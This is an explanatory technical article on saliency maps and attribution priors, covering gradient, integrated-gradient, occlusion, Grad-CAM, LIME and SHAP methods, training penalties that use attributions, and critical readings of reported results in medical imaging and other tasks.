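# Attribution Priors and Saliency Maps: How Far They Can Be Trusted to Explain Predictions

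## What saliency maps and attribution priors compute

A saliency map is a picture of which parts of an input mattered to one prediction by a machine-learning model. For an image classifier, it is usually a heat map laid over the image, with a score for every pixel or region. The procedure that computes the scores is called an attribution method. An attribution prior is a penalty applied during training that pushes these scores towards a pattern people want, such as high scores only inside the lungs on a chest X-ray. Both belong to explainable AI, the branch of machine learning that tries to make the behaviour of complex models understandable to people.

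In *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) trained a classifier to detect an enlarged heart in chest X-rays from two imaging centres. They drew 90% of the sick patients in the training set from one centre and reversed the arrangement in the test set. X-rays from the two centres differ in ways unrelated to the heart, sometimes near the edges of the image, so a model can do well in training by recognising the centre. A feature like this, which predicts the label in the training data but has no valid connection with the task, is called a shortcut. Here the shortcut causes errors on the test set because of distribution shift, a difference between the data a model learns from and the data it is later used on.

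In such a case, a saliency map can be used to check the finished model or to steer its training. The average map for this classifier showed more weight on the patients' shoulders than the map for a classifier whose training data had no link between centre and disease. A developer who sees a bright shoulder has reason to suspect a shortcut. To steer training, somebody marks the region that should decide the prediction, called a mask, and a penalty can then discourage the model from relying on anything outside it. For the heart task, the mask was a circle that left out the edges of the image. Attribution methods differ in what their scores measure, and this determines what either use can achieve.

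### From gradients to contributions

An attribution method takes a model f and an input x, with features x₁, x₂ and so on (pixels, for example), and returns one number per feature. The output of interest, f(x), is usually the score for one class. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* that there is only one prediction to divide among as many unknown scores as there are features, so infinitely many answers fit. Each method therefore has to adopt some definition of what it means for a feature to matter.

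The input gradient method measures each pixel's importance with a derivative. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, started from a linear model, f(x) = w·x + b, where the size of each weight in w shows how much its pixel counts. A deep network is not linear, but near any given image it can be approximated by a linear function whose weights are the partial derivatives ∂f/∂xᵢ. So they computed the derivative of the class score with respect to every pixel and took its absolute value. For colour images, they kept the largest value across the colour channels. A bright pixel in the resulting map is one where a very small change would move the score a lot. Computing the map takes a single backward pass through the network, the same operation training uses to adjust the weights.

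A model with one feature shows what the derivative leaves out. Let

f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x).

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) argues against plain gradients using a function with a single feature, x. The output is 0 at x = 0, rises with slope 1 until x = 1, and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the function is flat, so the gradient is 0 and the saliency map is blank, even though moving x from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1. This effect is usually called saturation.

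A feature's sensitivity differs from its contribution. Sensitivity is how much the output would change if the feature changed slightly from its present value. Contribution is how much of the output comes from the feature having its present value instead of some other one. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the difference with an investment example. Suppose the capital after ten years is 1.05 times a first investment plus 10 times a second, and somebody put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second. For deciding where to invest the next dollar, the derivatives matter, and the second investment is far better because its derivative is 10 against 1.05. But explaining the final $115,000 requires the contributions, which are $105,000 from the first investment and only $10,000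 from the second.

The same split shows up in trained networks. In a simulated regression task, *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) found that plain gradients always gave features with a linear effect a score of about one, regardless of how much those features actually affected the prediction.

Integrated gradients measure contribution. The method needs a reference input, x′, which stands for the absence of whatever the features carry; for images Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a black picture. It then moves in a straight line from x′ to x, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies the average by the distance the feature travelled:

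IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

In practice, a computer approximates the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 points on the line. For the one-feature model, with reference input 0, the line runs from 0 to 2. The slope is 1 on the first half and 0 on the second, so the average slope is ½. Multiplying this by the change in x, which is 2, gives x an integrated gradients score of 1, whereas the gradient gave it 0.

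That score equals the change in output, f(2) − f(0). With many features the scores still add up in this way:

IG₁ + IG₂ + … = f(x) − f(x′).

The scores sum to the change in output from the reference input, a property called completeness. To prove this, let g(α) be the output at a fraction α of the way along the line from x′ to x. By the chain rule, the slope of g is the sum over all features of (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂f/∂xᵢ. Integrating the slope from 0 to 1 gives g(1) − g(0), which is f(x) − f(x′).

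Completeness fixes the sum of the attributions, but how that sum is divided among the features depends on the reference input. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, work through the case f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ × x₂ at the input (1, 1). From the reference (0, 0), each feature gets ½. From the reference (1, 0), the first feature gets 0 and the second gets 1, because only the second one changed. Both answers are correct for the comparison they make. Similarly, in an image, a black pixel compared with a black reference scores zero however the model uses it, because its value is the same in both.

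### Occlusion, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP

Occlusion scores a patch of the input without using derivatives. It covers the patch, runs the model again and measures how far the output falls, so the score is f(x) minus f(x with the patch covered). Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, moved a grey square across photographs and plotted the probability of the correct class at each position. In a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, covering the dog's face made that probability drop sharply, and the model's top prediction became "tennis ball". The map depends on the size of the patch, as Ancona and colleagues show with squares of several sizes on one image. The scores also need not sum to the output. For x₁ × x₂ at (1, 1), setting either feature to zero reduces the output from 1 to 0, so each feature scores 1 and the total is 2.

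Grad-CAM, short for gradient-weighted class activation mapping, works on a layer inside the network. A convolutional network passes an image through successive layers of filters, and each layer holds a stack of grids, or channels, that record where in the image each filter responds. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, take the last such layer and compute the gradient of the class score with respect to every cell of every channel. The average gradient over a channel becomes that channel's weight. The map is the weighted sum of the channels with negative values set to zero:

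map = max(0, Σₖ wₖ × Aᵏ), where wₖ is the average of ∂f/∂Aᵏ over all positions in channel k.

They drop the negative values to keep only evidence for the class. In the networks they used, the result is a grid of 14 by 14 cells, which software then stretches to the size of the image. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a textbook, explains that pixel gradients are finer but noisy, while the coarser channels carry more information about the class. A Grad-CAM map does not divide up the output pixel by pixel, so completeness in the sense above does not apply.

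LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) replaces the model, near one input, with a simpler model that people can read. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed it to work on any classifier, using nothing except the classifier's inputs and outputs. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) divides the image version into segmentation, perturbation and attribution. Segmentation cuts the image into superpixels, which are connected patches of similar pixels. Perturbation makes many copies of the image, each with a random selection of superpixels in grey, and runs the classifier on all of them. Attribution fits a linear model that predicts the classifier's output from which superpixels were visible, and gives more weight to copies that resemble the original. In symbols, LIME chooses the simple model g that minimises

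Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g),

where z runs over the altered copies, π(z) is larger for copies closer to the original, and Ω(g) keeps g simple, for example by allowing no more than ten superpixels. The coefficients of g are the scores.

For text, LIME scores words instead of superpixels. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out messages. The highest-scoring words included "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. These words are another shortcut, which the held-out accuracy had not revealed.

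SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) borrows a rule from game theory for sharing a joint payoff among players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, start from the model's average prediction, the best guess when no feature is known. Reveal the features one at a time, and credit each with the change in expected output at the moment it appears. Because the credit depends on the order, the SHAP score is the average over all possible orders:

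φᵢ = average over orders of [v(features before i, and i) − v(features before i)],

where v is the expected output when only the listed features are known. The scores sum to f(x) minus the average prediction, so SHAP has completeness too, with the data as a whole in the role of the reference input. Lundberg and Lee call this local accuracy.

The number of feature subsets doubles with each added feature, so software has to estimate the average. One estimator, Kernel SHAP, is LIME's regression with a particular choice of weights and no simplicity term. The calculation also needs a rule for filling in the features that are still hidden. Lundberg and Lee define v using values typical given the known features, then simplify by treating the features as independent. Sarpong and Commey note that the two rules give different scores whenever features are correlated, as neighbouring pixels nearly always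 are.

Two methods that satisfy completeness can still disagree on the same model with the same reference input. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example f = min(x₁, x₂), with reference (0, 0) and input (1, 3). Integrated gradients credit x₁ with the full output of 1, because x₁ is the smaller number along the straight line from reference to input. The Shapley rule gives each feature ½, because the output rises only when the second feature is changed to its input value, whichever feature is changed first. They call the choice between these results somewhat subjective.

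### The form of an attribution prior

All these scores are functions of the model's parameters, so a developer can put them into the objective that training minimises. Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, state the general form:

minimise over θ: L(θ; X, y) + λ × Ω(Φ(θ, X)).

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, X for the training inputs and y for their labels. L is the ordinary prediction loss, which is large when the predictions are wrong. Φ(θ, X) is the table of attribution scores for the training inputs, and Ω is a penalty that turns this table into a single number. The weight λ sets how much the penalty counts relative to the prediction loss. At λ = 0 the prior has no effect, and at a very large λ training will favor the scores people want at the expense of accuracy.

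Ordinary regularisation has the same form but penalises the parameters instead. Penalising attributions has the advantage that people often have a view about which features should count, but hardly ever about what value an individual weight should take. The word "prior" comes from statistics, where it means a belief held before seeing the data. Ω encodes, on a logarithmic scale, how probable each pattern of scores seemed beforehand.

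The simplest penalty that uses a mask adds up the squared input gradients of all pixels outside the marked region. Other penalties need no mask, such as one that penalizes large differences between the scores of neighbouring pixels. The penalty must be differentiable because training uses its gradient to update the model.

The choice of attribution method also affects what a prior penalizes during training. In the one-feature model above, suppose the developer wants the model to ignore x. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so a penalty on the gradient is also 0, even though the whole output comes from x. A penalty on integrated gradients from 0 would instead apply to a score of 1. With any method, the objective includes only training images, so the prior can affect results on images from a new hospital only through what the model learns.

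### Scoring the map and scoring the model

To tell whether a prior worked, researchers have to measure both the map and the predictions. The usual measure for the map is intersection over union (IoU), the area two regions share divided by the area they cover together. It runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. Because a saliency map has graded scores, it needs a cut-off before it can be compared with a sharp-edged mask. Viviano and colleagues kept only the highest-scoring pixels, as many as the mask contained. If the mask has 100 pixels and 50 of the top 100 fall inside it, the shared area is 50, the combined area is 150 and the IoU is one third.

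An IoU means little without the size of the mask. Randomly scattered scores reach an IoU of about one third when the mask fills half the image, but less than 0.03 when it fills a twentieth. Values for a large circle over the chest are therefore not comparable with values for a small box around a patch of pneumonia.

Medical imaging studies usually measure predictions by the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so a perfect ranking scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. The heart classifier of Viviano and colleagues reached 0.93 when neither the training nor the test data linked disease to imaging centre, and 0.70 when the training data contained such a link and the test data reversed it. An AUC below 0.5 means that the model is systematically wrong, a typical sign that it learned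 a shortcut whose link to the disease is reversed in the test data. In a pneumonia task, they linked the disease to the direction from which the X-ray was taken, then reversed the link for testing. The ordinary classifier scored 0.20, meaning that it ranked a healthy patient as more likely to have pneumonia than a sick one four times out of five.

### Three questions in one word

Calling a saliency map an explanation can mean at least three things: that it looks right to an expert, that it describes what the model does, or that it shows why the model fails on new data.

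How right a map looks is its plausibility, which Jacovi and Goldberg's *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) defines as how convincing an interpretation is to humans. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) adds that an interpretation can be convincing regardless of whether the model was correct or the interpretation is true to the model. The IoU between a map and an expert's mask measures plausibility, since it compares the map with a human expectation and not with the model's workings. Ancona and colleagues warn that judging methods by eye favours those that match the viewer's expectations over those that may reflect the network more closely.

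Jacovi and Goldberg define faithfulness as how accurately an interpretation reflects the model's true reasoning process. A saliency map is faithful to the extent that its scores match what the output depends on. Neither plausibility nor faithfulness guarantees the other. A program that outlined the heart on every X-ray, without ever running the classifier, would produce highly plausible maps with no faithfulness. Completeness doesn't guarantee faithfulness either, since a map could assign the entire change in output to one arbitrary pixel and its scores would still sum to that change. Because nobody can observe a network's reasoning directly and compare the map with it, researchers rely on indirect tests. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, notes that these tests make different assumptions and that their results can vary from one task or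 model to another.

Even a faithful map may not explain why a model fails on new data. A map shows where in the image the score comes from, but not which property of that place the model uses or whether that property will still be linked with the disease at another hospital. Some properties are not tied to a location, as in Ribeiro and colleagues' example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro", which no selection of superpixels can explain. The scores also concern one prediction relative to a reference input, whereas a failure to generalise concerns many predictions and two sets of data.

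Suppose the map of the heart classifier is bright at the shoulder. A radiologist would find this implausible, but the map may well be faithful. To conclude that the model's use of the shoulder made the AUC fall to 0.70, we would also need to know that the shoulder is not equally useful to the model at the two centres, and that a model that didn't use it would have done better. If the map is bright at the heart instead, the model may be measuring the heart, or it may be picking up a difference in contrast between two machines that is visible there.

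## Training a model through its attributions: methods and reported gains

Several rules often predict the labels in a training set about equally well, and standard training tends to learn the easiest one. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, proposed using attributions to change which rule a model learns. They reasoned that if explanations faithfully describe a model's behaviour, training the explanations to match expert knowledge should also bring the behaviour closer to that knowledge.

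The more obvious remedies for a known shortcut are to delete the offending pixels or to train on copies of the images in which those pixels vary. Ross and colleagues prefer a penalty because human masks are often imprecise. Deleting everything a bad mask marks would permanently remove useful evidence, whereas a penalty only discourages the model from using it. Varying the pixels also requires rules for what counts as a sensible variation, and these differ between fields. A penalty needs only the mask, which can differ between examples and can be missing for most of them.

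### Penalising the gradient outside the mask

Ross and colleagues minimise

L = −Σₙ Σₖ yₙₖ log ŷₙₖ + λ₁ Σₙ Σᵢ (Aₙᵢ × ∂/∂xₙᵢ Σₖ log ŷₙₖ)² + λ₂ Σⱼ θⱼ².

Here ŷₙₖ is the predicted probability of class k for example n, and yₙₖ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, so the part before λ₁ is the usual classification loss. The λ₁ term is the attribution prior, and the λ₂ term is ordinary regularisation. In the prior, Aₙᵢ is 1 if feature i should not matter for example n and 0 otherwise, so the penalty grows with the gradient at every feature the annotator has ruled out. The prior shrinks gradients for irrelevant features rather than enlarging them for relevant ones, because nobody knows in advance how large a relevant gradient should be.

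The logarithm matters because a penalty on plain probabilities would fade as the model grew surer of its training examples, even if it was sure because of the shortcut. With two classes, if p is the probability of one class and z is its log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), the derivative inside the penalty is (1 − 2p) × ∂z/∂xᵢ. For a confident prediction, this is about as large as ∂z/∂xᵢ itself. The derivative of the plain probability is p(1 − p) × ∂z/∂xᵢ, which nearly vanishes when p is close to 0 or 1.

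In each training step, the network makes predictions for a batch of examples. A backward pass computes the derivative of the summed log-probabilities with respect to every input feature, and the software multiplies these derivatives by A, squares them and adds them up. A second backward pass differentiates the whole loss with respect to the parameters, which the optimiser then adjusts. This second pass takes the derivative of a derivative, which makes each step slower than in ordinary training.

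Ross and colleagues tested the method on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, after adding a small grey square to a random corner of each image. The square's shade indicated the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. An ordinary network scored 55%, against 96% for the same network on unaltered digits. Penalising the gradient inside the squares restored accuracy to the level for unaltered digits. In another experiment, they added irrelevant flower measurements to a table of tumour data. The ordinary network's accuracy was 92%, but fell to 81% when they removed the flower measurements from the test set. The penalised network did almost equally well with and without them. In both experiments the penalty changed the network's predictions and not just its maps, although the experimenters knew exactly which features to mark.

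Annotating only some of the training images can be enough to change which rule a network learns. Without annotations, a network trained on tiny artificial images that either of two rules could classify always learned the rule about the corner pixels. Marking the corners as irrelevant in about 5% of the images made it learn the other rule instead, and 50 marked images were enough when every training batch included some of them. Good masks also reduced the amount of training data needed. With a penalty for relying on anything except the corners, the network reached 95% accuracy from fewer than 100 images, compared with almost 10,000 for ordinary training.

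λ₁ is hard to choose because developers normally pick such settings by accuracy on held-out validation data, which favours a model that exploits the shortcut if the validation data contain it too. Ross and colleagues recommend increasing λ₁ until the penalty and the prediction loss are of similar size, which in most of their experiments meant a value of 1,000. For developers without masks, they propose training a model, marking the features with the largest gradients as forbidden, training another model, and repeating. An expert then chooses among the resulting models. On the digits with grey squares, one repetition restored normal accuracy, but by the last repetition some models had started using the squares again.

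Simpson, Dutil and colleagues (2019), in *GradMask*, brought the idea to medical scans. Their mask outlines the lesion, and they penalise the gradient everywhere else:

L = Σₓ [L_c + ‖∂ŷ₁/∂x · (1 − x_seg)‖₂].

L_c is the classification loss, ŷ₁ is the output for the unhealthy class, and x_seg is 1 inside the lesion and 0 outside. A variant replaces ŷ₁ with the size of the difference between the unhealthy and healthy outputs, ‖ŷ₁ − ŷ₀‖. A pixel that raises both outputs equally does not change the diagnosis, so the variant does not penalize it.

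Simpson and colleagues tested this "contrast" variant on four small sets of scans, with 64 or 128 training images and 20 random seeds each. The average test AUC rose from 0.809 to 0.836 for liver scans, from 0.776 to 0.783 for pancreas tumours and from 0.864 to 0.877 for heart scans, but fell from 0.826 to 0.798 for brain tumours. If the 20 runs are independent, the clearest result is the loss on brain tumours, which is almost four times its standard error. The gain on liver scans is nearly three times its standard error, while the gains on the pancreas and heart are only a little larger than theirs. The paper summarises the outcome as an improvement of 1 to 3% and does not discuss the loss. The experiment measures overfitting on small datasets, but does not test how well a model works on scans from a different hospital, which is the problem that motivated the method.

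### Expected gradients

Both of these methods penalise plain gradients, so saturation can hide a feature from the penalty. Integrated gradients avoid this problem, but they are slow to compute and depend on a single reference input. Erion and colleagues cite a case in which putting integrated gradients into the loss made training up to 30 times slower. Their alternative, expected gradients, averages over many reference inputs:

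EGᵢ(x) = average over x′ and α of [(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ],

where x′ is a random training example and α a random number between 0 and 1. For any fixed x′, averaging over α gives the integrated gradients score. Averaging over x′ as well replaces the black image with the whole training set, so a black pixel can now receive a score. The scores add up to f(x) minus the model's average output.

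Writing the score as an average lets the software estimate it with little computation. The software draws one x′ and one α and evaluates the bracket once, instead of computing the whole integral for every reference. The x′ can come from the images already in the current batch, so the only extra work is one more gradient calculation per step. The estimate for a single image is very noisy, but training already relies on noisy estimates because each step uses a small batch in place of the full dataset, and the errors average out over thousands of steps. Erion and colleagues found that one draw per step was enough in their image experiments.

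A penalty on attributions estimated from single random draws also penalises the variability of those draws, so it differs from the penalty the developer specified. For example, in the one-feature model f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x) at x = 2, with every reference at 0, each draw multiplies a distance of 2 by a slope that is 1 when α is below ½ and 0 when it is above. The draws are equally likely to be 2 or 0, and they average to the correct score of 1. Squaring each draw before averaging gives 2, but the square of the correct score is 1. This does little harm when the aim is for the model to ignore a feature, because every draw is zero once it does. It could matter more for other targets. Erion and colleagues used one draw for images, 10 for drug response and 100 for predicting mortality.

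### Priors about smoothness, related genes and sparsity

The masks above tell the model which features to ignore. Erion and colleagues wanted to express looser beliefs, about how the scores should relate to one another. For images, they penalise differences between neighbouring pixels:

Ω_pixel = Σ |φᵢ₊₁,ⱼ − φᵢ,ⱼ| + |φᵢ,ⱼ₊₁ − φᵢ,ⱼ|,

where φᵢ,ⱼ is the score of the pixel in row i and column j, and the sum covers all pixels and training images. They first divide each map by its standard deviation. Otherwise the network could reduce the penalty by shrinking all its scores, without changing any predictions.

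They tested this penalty on CIFAR-10, 60,000 small photographs in ten categories, and then added random noise to the test images. At high noise levels, the penalised network was more than twice as accurate as the ordinary one. On clean images, the penalty lowered accuracy from 0.93 to 0.85. The same penalty on plain gradients did not produce this robustness to noise. All figures are averages over five training runs.

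The size of this trade-off depends on how λ was chosen. The chosen value gave the smoothest maps while keeping test accuracy within 10% of the ordinary network's, a limit that allowed a large loss. Under a stricter limit of 1%, clean accuracy was 0.925, against 0.930 for the ordinary network, and the gain in robustness was small. Penalising plain gradients also gave a small gain under that limit, and on MNIST the two penalties performed about equally well. Expected gradients therefore have a clear advantage here only for a developer willing to give up several points of accuracy. Neither comparison network was trained on noisy images, the usual way to prepare a classifier for noise.

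Their drug-response experiment used a different kind of prior knowledge. The network predicted how strongly a drug would act on cancer cells from a patient with acute myeloid leukaemia, given the activity of the patient's genes. Biologists know that many genes work together, and a public database, HumanBase, records how strongly each pair is linked. The penalty encourages linked genes to have similar scores:

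Ω_graph = Σᵢⱼ Wᵢⱼ (φ̄ᵢ − φ̄ⱼ)².

Wᵢⱼ is the strength of the link between genes i and j, and φ̄ᵢ is the average size of gene i's score over all samples. Here, no one has to look at a map and decide where the evidence should be.

The data covered 218 patients and 145 drugs, and no patient appeared in both the training and test sets. Over ten training runs of each network, the network with the graph prior explained significantly more of the variation in drug response than the one with no prior (t = 3.59, p = 0.002). It also did better than a graph convolutional network, which has the gene links built into its layers (t = 3.30, p = 0.004). A randomly scrambled graph, additional training without the penalty, and the same penalty on plain gradients all gave no significant improvement, which supports the biological explanation. The penalty's weight was set as in Ross and colleagues, so that its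 initial size matched that of the other loss terms.

The highest-scoring genes in the network with the prior were concentrated in 155 known biological pathways, compared with two in the ordinary network. This is weaker evidence than the improved predictions, because the penalty favours such a result by spreading credit among related genes.

For the mortality experiment, Erion and colleagues wanted a model that relied on only a few medical measurements. They used the Gini coefficient, best known as a measure of income inequality, which is high when a few features hold most of the total score:

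Ω_sparse = −Σᵢⱼ |φ̄ᵢ − φ̄ⱼ| / (p × Σᵢ φ̄ᵢ),

where p is the number of features. The minus sign rewards inequality. The task was to predict whether a person would be alive ten years after a health survey of 13,000 people. The networks trained on only 100 people, with another 100 for choosing settings and the rest for testing. Erion and colleagues repeated this with 200 random selections.

The sparsity prior gave a higher average test AUC than every established method tested. Its average lead over an unpenalised network was 22 times the standard error of that lead. Over the closest established method, a standard penalty on the size of the parameters, it was 4.3 times the standard error. This is the paper's fairest comparison, because every method's weight was chosen in the same way, by validation AUC over the same wide range. The result shows that the benefit doesn't depend on which people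 were in the training set, but all 200 selections came from one survey, so it doesn't show how the model would do on a different population.

### Penalising groups of features

Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretations are Useful*, gave each digit in MNIST its own colour and then inverted the colours for testing. Colour is a shortcut that covers the same pixels as the digit, so no mask can separate the two. They therefore penalised the contributions of individual pixels, which reveal only colour, but not those of combinations, which are needed to reveal shape.

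This requires a method that can score groups as well as single features. Contextual decomposition follows a chosen group of features through the network, splitting the result of every layer into a part β that comes from the group and a part γ that contains everything else. At the end, β is the group's score. The loss is

L = Σᵢ prediction lossᵢ + λ Σᵢ Σ_S ‖β(xᵢ,S) − target(xᵢ,S)‖₁,

where S runs over the groups the developer wants to control, and the target for an irrelevant group is zero. On the coloured digits, the unpenalised network scored 0.2%, as did one trained with the penalty of Ross and colleagues. Expected gradients reached 10%, the same as guessing, and contextual decomposition reached 31%. That is a real change in what the network uses, though still far from good digit recognition. With grey squares in the corners instead, all three penalties scored 97% or more.

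Rieger and colleagues also worked with photographs of skin lesions. Coloured patches appear next to about half of the benign lesions in the dataset and none of the malignant ones. Software located the patches by their colour, and the penalty pushed their contribution towards zero. On test images without patches, AUC rose from 0.87 to 0.89. Leaving images with patches out of the training set gave 0.88. The gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues lowered AUC to 0.75, but memory limits had prevented a proper search for its best settings.

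Doctors also include a ruler in roughly 13% of photographs of cancerous lesions, compared with 5% for benign ones. Both the ordinary and the penalised network learned to use the ruler, so the penalty had dealt with only the shortcut that the researchers marked.

Rieger and colleagues also tested the penalty on predicting which defendants would reoffend. An ordinary network wrongly recommended jail for 47% of the black defendants who did not reoffend and 22% of the white ones. Hiding race from the network changed these rates only to 44% and 23%. When the researchers instead used the penalty to make the network put more weight on race and its interactions with other features, the rates fell to 39% and 20%, with slightly higher overall accuracy. They explain that features such as age are distributed differently in the two groups, so a model needs information about the group to interpret them.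 An attribution map that gave no weight to race would have looked fairer, even though the network trained without race wrongly recommended jail for more black defendants than the one trained to use it.

### The dispute over speed

Contextual decomposition needs no derivative of a derivative, and Rieger and colleagues described it as often orders of magnitude faster than gradient-based penalties. They left expected gradients out of the skin-cancer comparison because, they said, training was too slow and needed too much memory. They measured a much smaller difference in speed on the digits with grey squares. One pass through the training data took 4.7 seconds with ordinary training, 17.8 with expected gradients and 17.1 with contextual decomposition, which used more memory than expected gradients.

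Erion and colleagues reran the skin-cancer task and found that expected gradients ran faster and used less memory than contextual decomposition. They attribute the original claim to differences in set-up. Rieger and colleagues had trained only the last layers of the network and computed the earlier layers' outputs in advance, but had not done the same for expected gradients. Erion and colleagues accept that contextual decomposition is probably faster when a developer retrains only part of a network and wants to control a few groups of features. Scoring every pixel separately with contextual decomposition would need one additional forward pass per pixel, which makes it impractical for a smoothness penalty.

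Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021), in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*, found a way to compute integrated gradients exactly in a single pass, provided that the network has a particular form. Most layers multiply their inputs by weights and then add a constant, called a bias. Without these constants, many common networks satisfy F(αx) = αF(x) for any positive α, so doubling the input doubles the output. Differentiating both sides with respect to x shows that the gradient at αx equals the gradient at x. It is therefore the same all along the line from a zero reference to the input, and there is nothing left to average:

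IGᵢ(x) = xᵢ × ∂F(x)/∂xᵢ.

They call this score X-Gradient. It does not apply to the one-feature model above, whose constants keep its output at 1 when x doubles from 1 to 2. Removing the biases reduced accuracy only slightly on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For ResNet-50, a widely used image network, the share of images with the correct label among the top five predictions fell from 92.6% to 91.1%.

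Hesse and colleagues then repeated the mortality experiment with the same sparsity penalty. X-Gradient gave a higher AUC than the other methods that need only one gradient calculation, including expected gradients with one draw. Expected gradients needed about 32 draws per step to match X-Gradient, and did slightly better with more. So one draw may be enough to smooth an image map but not to get the full benefit of a sparsity prior. With 32 draws, a training step for ResNet-50 took about 130 times as long as with X-Gradient. However, X-Gradient fixes the reference input at zero, which again tends to give low scores to features with values near zero.

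### Hiding regions during training

More recent methods measure importance by hiding parts of the image instead of taking derivatives at the input. In *Did Models Learn Sufficiently?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) address the concern that a model may recognise a swan by its head alone and fail when the head is out of view. During training, their method searches for the regions whose removal would push the prediction towards a similar class, such as from goose to coot. It fills these regions with blurred or averaged colours and trains on the altered image under its original label, so the model has to learn from what remains. The loss is the ordinary classification loss on both the original and altered images.

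This method uses attributions only to decide which training images to create. It is not an attribution prior in the strict sense, since the loss does not penalize the scores and nobody specifies where the evidence should be. The evaluation measured model behaviour. For CLIP, a model pretrained on images and captions, accuracy improved by 5.70% on ImageNet and by 18.04% on ImageNet-R, which contains drawings, sculptures and other renditions of the same kinds of objects. Accuracy under random noise improved by about 4%.

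Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Where Not to Learn*, combine a similar search with human masks. They divide each image into 50 regions and rate a set of regions S by

F(S) = p(y | only S visible) + 1 − p(y | S hidden),

where p(y) is the model's probability for the correct class. The rating is high if S is enough for the prediction and the prediction fails without it. A greedy search ranks the regions by how much each adds. If the top region lies outside the mask, the loss includes its rating as a penalty. For lower-ranked regions outside the mask, the loss includes whatever they add to the rating. Because the method looks at the output after hiding pixels, a flat gradient does not conceal a region's contribution. The search is slow, so it runs only every tenth step, and only for images that the model classifies correctly with confidence above 0.75.

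Chen and colleagues included two controls that use the same masks without attributions, to test whether the attribution penalty improves on using the masks alone. One randomly blanks out the background during training, and the other pastes the object onto a different background. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over three runs, for three kinds of image model on two datasets.

| Dataset and model | Ordinary fine-tuning | Background blanked | Background swapped | Attribution penalty |
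|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency-Bench, CLIP | 61.61 | 64.35 | 64.78 | 65.43 |
| Saliency-Bench, ViT | 53.82 | 57.45 | 58.76 | 58.06 |
| Saliency-Bench, ResNet-101 | 41.16 | 56.29 | 55.91 | 55.90 |
| ImageNet-S, CLIP | 79.05 | 80.05 | 80.62 | 79.84 |
| ImageNet-S, ViT | 79.05 | 76.94 | 74.89 | 79.44 |
| ImageNet-S, ResNet-101 | 70.30 | 70.76 | 69.13 | 73.14 |

The attribution penalty beats ordinary fine-tuning in every row and has the best average, but one of the controls scores highest in three of the six rows. The largest improvement, for ResNet-101 on Saliency-Bench, is just as large when training uses no attributions. These tests used ordinary images from the same datasets. The only test with noise was a single run, in which the penalised CLIP model remained more accurate than the ordinary one but lost 3.9 points of accuracy, while the ordinary model lost 0.8.

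In the same experiments, XIL, an older method that penalises activation maps outside the mask, improved the ViT model's maps on ImageNet-S, but its predictions got worse. The share of images whose map landed on the object rose from 87% to 91%, while accuracy dropped from 79% to 70%.

Chen and colleagues also trained a model that operates a phone from screenshots, using the outline of the correct button as the mask. It tapped the right place in 89.2% of cases, compared with 84.6% after ordinary fine-tuning and 86.2% with a control that used the outlines only to alter the screenshots. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct taps, with no attribution term, reached 87.7%. These percentages match 58, 55, 56 and 57 correct taps out of 65, so some methods may differ by only one tap, and each had only one training run. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, reinforcement learning raised tap accuracy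 but lowered the share of maps that landed on the button from 82% to 77%.

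## What can be proved about the conclusions a map supports

A developer who rejects a model because of its saliency map, or trains one to have a better map, assumes that a high score outside the mask means the model's output depends on what is there, and that a good model would not depend on it. Either assumption can be false even when the software computes the scores exactly. With integrated gradients or SHAP, models that behave in opposite ways near an input can have the same score. The best possible model for a task can also give a large weight to a feature that has no relation to the disease.

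### From a score to the model's behaviour

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) treats the user's question as a hypothesis test. Suppose an X-ray has a watermark and the user wants to know whether the model's output depends on one of the watermark's pixels. The null hypothesis is that the output stays the same when the pixel's value changes by up to δ. The alternative is that the output changes by at least ε somewhere in that range. The user knows nothing about the model except the attribution scores φ, and rejects the null hypothesis with probability h(φ). The function h can be any rule, such as rejecting whenever the pixel's score is above 0.1.

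Two numbers measure how good a rule is:

specificity = the smallest value of 1 − h(φ) among models that do not depend on the pixel,

sensitivity = the smallest value of h(φ) among models that do.

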